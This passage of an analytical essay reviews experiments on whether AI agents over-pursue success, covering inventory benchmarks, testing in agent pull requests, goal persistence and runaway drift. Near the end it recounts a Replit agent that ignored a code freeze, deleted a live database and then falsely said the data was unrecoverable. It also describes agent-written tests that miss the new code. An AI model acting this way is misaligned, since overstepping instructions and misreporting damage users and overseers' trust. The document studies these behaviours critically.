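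Without training, the model always ran a test before its first attempt, whatever the deductions for tests and attempts. The researchers then trained it on the task with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its score after deductions. The trained model ran fewer tests, an average of 2.13 instead of 2.67, but it still never tried code first, even when a test wasn't worth the deduction. It began to try code first only when a separate program gave it estimates of the file's format based on its name, and did so more often when the deduction for an attempt was relatively small.

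The model could do the necessary reasoning. In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize, and the agent could commit to a box or give up part of the prize to look inside one. If looking leaves 70% of the prize, the best policy is to look in the likeliest box until one has more than a 70% chance of holding the prize, then commit to that box. With the probabilities in its instructions and reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of 100 games. It did so in 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning.

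Giving the model the probabilities changed its information but not its objective, so its failures without them look like the result of habit and poor estimation rather than indifference to the penalties for retrieving and testing. The experiments also could not have revealed an agent like C, because the model had no way to keep adding protection. It could retrieve only once per question, and three tests revealed everything about a file's format. A correct answer was always worth the same, and no people did the tasks. The results therefore show only how one small model responded to penalties, and larger models may estimate their own chances much better.

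### Spare stock at two prices

For a comparison with people, the best source is the newsvendor problem. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B the version from Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, in which the best order falls from 225 units to 75 when the cost of a unit rises from 3 francs to 9. Each model played 15 rounds, with feedback after every round, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times with different demand. The human figures are from the original experiment:

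| Buyer | Average order at 3 francs | Average order at 9 francs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

People adjusted their orders only slightly to the price, and the models barely adjusted theirs. LLaMA-8B even ordered more units when they were more expensive. At 9 francs a unit, an order of 175 loses an expected 84 francs a round, while the average human order earns about 46.

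GPT-4 ordered a little more than the average demand of about 150 units at both 9 francs and 3 francs. This fits a rule of thumb much better than an attempt to buy as much protection against shortages as possible. The orders at 9 francs alone could fit either explanation, but at 3 francs GPT-4 bought 43 units too few.

The models' written explanations also fit this pattern. "Balance" was a dominant theme, and GPT-4o once ordered 230 units of the product whose best order was 75, explaining that it was balancing profit against the risk of leftover stock. Some models calculated the best order correctly and then moved away from it. This makes it harder to test whether an agent understands a price, because an agent that gives the right number when asked and then buys a different one isn't necessarily ignoring the cost. The experimenter should also look at the direction in which the order differs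 from the right number. GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved towards the middle.

GPT-4o responded almost perfectly once its instructions included the formula for the best order. In a version with demand between 901 and 1,200 units, where the best reduction was again 150, GPT-4o cut its order by 150.2, GPT-4 by 132 and LLaMA-8B by 1. GPT-4o's weakness was therefore similar to that of Qwen3-8B, which also weighed a cost correctly when it was given the hardest part of the calculation.

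*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pull towards average demand in most of the five models it tested. It scored their orders on a scale where 0 is the best order and 1 is the average demand. On a product with a high profit margin, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4 and GPT-4o about 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, which means that it ordered less than the average demand when it should have ordered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model free of the bias. A prompt that asked for slower, more reflective thinking reduced Qwen2.5-72B's score from 0.7 to about 0.26.

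*AIM-Bench* also includes a harder task, in which stock carries over between periods and delivery times are uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B held an average of 6.8 periods' worth of demand in this task, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4.1. Yet it ran out of stock about as often, in 26% of periods compared with 25%, and its costs were almost twice as high. A success maximizer would have gained at least some protection from so much extra stock, so maximizing doesn't seem to explain Qwen's behavior, though the stock level alone might suggest it. The benchmark had no human participants, so it can't show how much stock a professional would have held.

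All these models are now old, and newer ones manage stock better in at least one setting. In the beer game, a classroom exercise, four players run successive stages of a supply chain, and small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. All five *AIM-Bench* models produced such swings. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long et al., 2026) found that a newer reasoning model outperformed human teams without any special preparation, and that optimized models reduced costs by up to 67% relative to those teams. The models' decisions still varied considerably from one run to the next, so a few runs may be a poor guide to how much protection an agent adds. Costs this low make it unlikely that the models hoarded stock regardless of expense, but we can't tell from them how the models would have responded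 if storage had cost more.

### A newer model that holds too much stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, did vary that price. They built 1,320 inventory problems, some with invented demand and some from sales of the clothing company H&M. Each problem stated the profit on a sale and the cost of storing an unsold unit for one period. The profit was equal to the storage cost in some problems, four times as large in others and 19 times as large in the rest. Their main results are for Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested alone and in combination with a standard ordering formula. The table gives the share of periods with stock left over:

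| Who sets the order | Profit equals storage cost | Profit is 4 times as large | Profit is 19 times as large | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47.0% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 12.7 points |
| Formula, using Gemini's forecast | 58.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 10.5 points |
| Gemini, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 67.2% | 71.2% | 74.1% | 6.9 points |
| Gemini alone | 73.6% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 points |

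The more control Gemini had, the more often it had stock left over and the less it responded to the costs. Of the results on price, this is the closest to agent C's pattern, because Gemini kept a high level of protection and barely changed it in response to a cost stated in its instructions. The formula is the right comparison for the last column because even a perfect manager could not have matched the costs exactly, since some deliveries took several periods and some never arrived.

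Maximizing is still not the best explanation. Gemini had no leftover stock in about a quarter of periods, even when a lost sale cost 19 times as much as storing a unit. An agent trying only to avoid running out could have ordered ten times as much. Late and missing deliveries made some shortages unavoidable, so this figure isn't conclusive, but the pattern also fits a model that habitually orders somewhat too much and doesn't use the two costs to calculate how much to order. When the formula did this calculation with Gemini's own demand forecast, orders again showed most of the expected response to costs.

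A direct test would cap the warehouse's size and then double the cap. A success maximizer would fill the extra space, while a model that habitually overorders a little would leave it empty. Baek and colleagues did not run this test. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of price, because the analysis compares only the ratio of profit to storage cost.

The study had 69 human participants, but they always had help from the formula or an AI model, so it didn't measure how people perform unaided. People given the formula's recommendation earned 46.6% of the ideal profit, compared with 37.6% for the formula alone. People given Gemini's recommendation earned 53.4%, compared with 48.2% for Gemini and the formula without a person. These figures show that people added useful judgment, but not how their stock levels would have changed with the price of storage.

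### Tests in real projects

Experiments with stock differ greatly from the work that most agents do. In software projects, a common safeguard is to include tests with a change. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people do this with and without an agent's help. It examined 6,582 pull requests that people made with one of five coding agents and 3,122 that people made mainly by themselves. All came from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity.

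Of the pull requests made with agents, 42.9% included tests, compared with 40.0% of the others. This small difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large. The share of test code seems to differ much more. Among pull requests that included tests, test code made up 40.0% of the changed lines for agents and 23.2% for people.

However, this gap arises mostly because people's pull requests contained about twice as much other code. The totals that Milanese and colleagues report work out to about 411 lines of test code per pull request for agents and 378 for people, a difference of 9%. People also changed more test files, an average of 6.7 compared with 3.4 for agents. They therefore appear to test more when measured by the number of files, even though tests make up a larger share of the lines in agents' pull requests.

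A few very large pull requests can also dominate such totals, so the researchers compared individual pull requests and found a small difference. In a random pair of pull requests with tests, one from each group, the one made with an agent would have the larger share of test code about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. VeeReview also found tests somewhat more often in agents' pull requests than in people's, although its other measurements were unreliable.

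None of this is evidence of maximizing. A slightly higher count would be a weak sign of it even in a controlled experiment, and here nobody controlled the stakes, the resources a test required or which tasks each group did. Popular projects often require tests, which would push both groups towards the same rate. A person was also involved in every pull request made with an agent, and may have asked for the tests or deleted some of them. The data are most useful as a reason not to assume that agents in ordinary use add far more safeguards than people do.

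An agent's tests may also protect very little. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of dozens of projects with and without those contributed by agents. They measured coverage, the share of newly added lines of code that run during testing. Coverage is only a minimum requirement, because a test can run a line and still pass when its result is wrong, but tests can't protect a line they never run.

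The agents' tests raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java projects and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python projects. But coverage rose in only 23 of the 64 Java pull requests with test changes and 136 of the 605 in Python. Some of the Java code already had full coverage, so it could not improve. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain included new tests that missed the lines the agent had added.

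An agent with any skill that was trying to maximize success would aim its tests at the new code, where a new mistake is most likely. Tests that miss the new code are more consistent with a routine of including a test file with each finished change, whatever the file tests. An experimenter who only counted tests would credit all of these agents with a safeguard.

### Staying with a goal for too long

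A success maximizer keeps working toward a goal after further effort is no longer worthwhile. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied a related tendency with a fishing game. The player chooses to fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each turn brings a new offer of all three. Accepting more of the same animal adds to the net, while choosing a different one empties it first. Every full net earns a point. The offers sometimes change suddenly, so it can be better to abandon a half-full net and switch animals.

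The researchers estimated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. The best possible player scores 0, a positive score means staying too long, and a negative score means leaving too early. Each model played 40 times:

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
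| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too high to calculate | Fewer than people |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People stayed with a goal too long, and so did every model except Centaur, which its developers had trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices. GPT-5 was more persistent than the average person, but by less than the standard deviation among people, so many of its runs would fall within the human range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far outside that range, abandoning a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

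Another game suggests that Claude looks single-minded because it repeats its choices, not because it is devoted to success. In the main experiment, 175 people and the same models chose which of six potions to make and tried to discover the recipes. Claude and GPT-5 both chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. GPT-5 had usually found a working recipe, and 87% of its attempts succeeded. Claude kept choosing the same potion even though only 7% of its attempts succeeded.

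GPT-5's choices fit an agent that maximizes successful attempts, because repeating a known recipe is the surest way to succeed. This repetition left it less prepared for a later surprise test on all six recipes, in which it was right 22% of the time, compared with 64% for people. But neither game let players buy extra protection for a goal they had already achieved, so the results can't show whether the models would do the endless checking in Bostrom's argument. The models also date from 2025, and Molinaro and colleagues point out that Gemini may have matched people in the fishing game because its training included the published data.

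The experiments in *BioBlue* (2025) come closer to Bostrom's example. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep a quantity near a target over many steps, with penalties for having too much as well as too little. The models often managed this at first, but in some runs they later began to increase the quantity without limit and seldom recovered. This resembles runaway maximizing more than anything in the stock experiments does, because the models had already shown that they could keep to the target. However, the same drift might occur if a model started copying its own recent actions, and the experiments didn't test whether the models would give something up to make success more certain.

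### Too little protection

Agents also leave out safeguards that would have been worth adding. Dipongkor and colleagues' collection includes 4,387 agent pull requests that changed working code, and 50.4% of these changed no tests. Some of this code already had tests from the project's developers, but in 64.8% of the Python pull requests for which the researchers could measure coverage, existing tests ran none of the new lines.

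The largest gaps were in error-handling code, which runs only when something goes wrong, such as a missing file or a failed connection. Tests missed 81% of the lines that agents added inside error-catching blocks in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. An agent that put the success of its work above everything else would test this code with particular care. However, the study did not compare agents with human programmers, who may neglect error handling just as often.

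Anthropic's examples of Claude Opus 4.8's shortcomings show that recent models also skip easy precautions. GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of serious flags for misbehavior suggests improvement. But those flags cover many kinds of misconduct, so the lower rate doesn't show that Astra makes more backups.

A well-known case of data loss closely resembles the database job. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He got it back by returning the database to an earlier state.

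The data survived because an earlier state of the database was available. The agent had not saved a copy before deleting anything, though even a rough calculation would have favored making one. If the deletion had a 1% chance of being a mistake and the records were worth $100,000, a recoverable copy would have prevented an expected loss of about $1,000 for a few minutes of computing. The agent could also have obeyed the freeze, which would have required even less computing.

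The incident rules out an agent that always puts the company's data first, but it fits several other explanations. The agent may have misjudged the risk, forgotten the instruction or cared only about finishing the task. To distinguish these, an experimenter could repeat the situation in a sandbox and make backups instant and free. An agent that skips backups only to save time should then start making them. If the agent still deletes the database without a backup, the experimenter can tell it the risk of a mistaken deletion and see whether its behavior changes.
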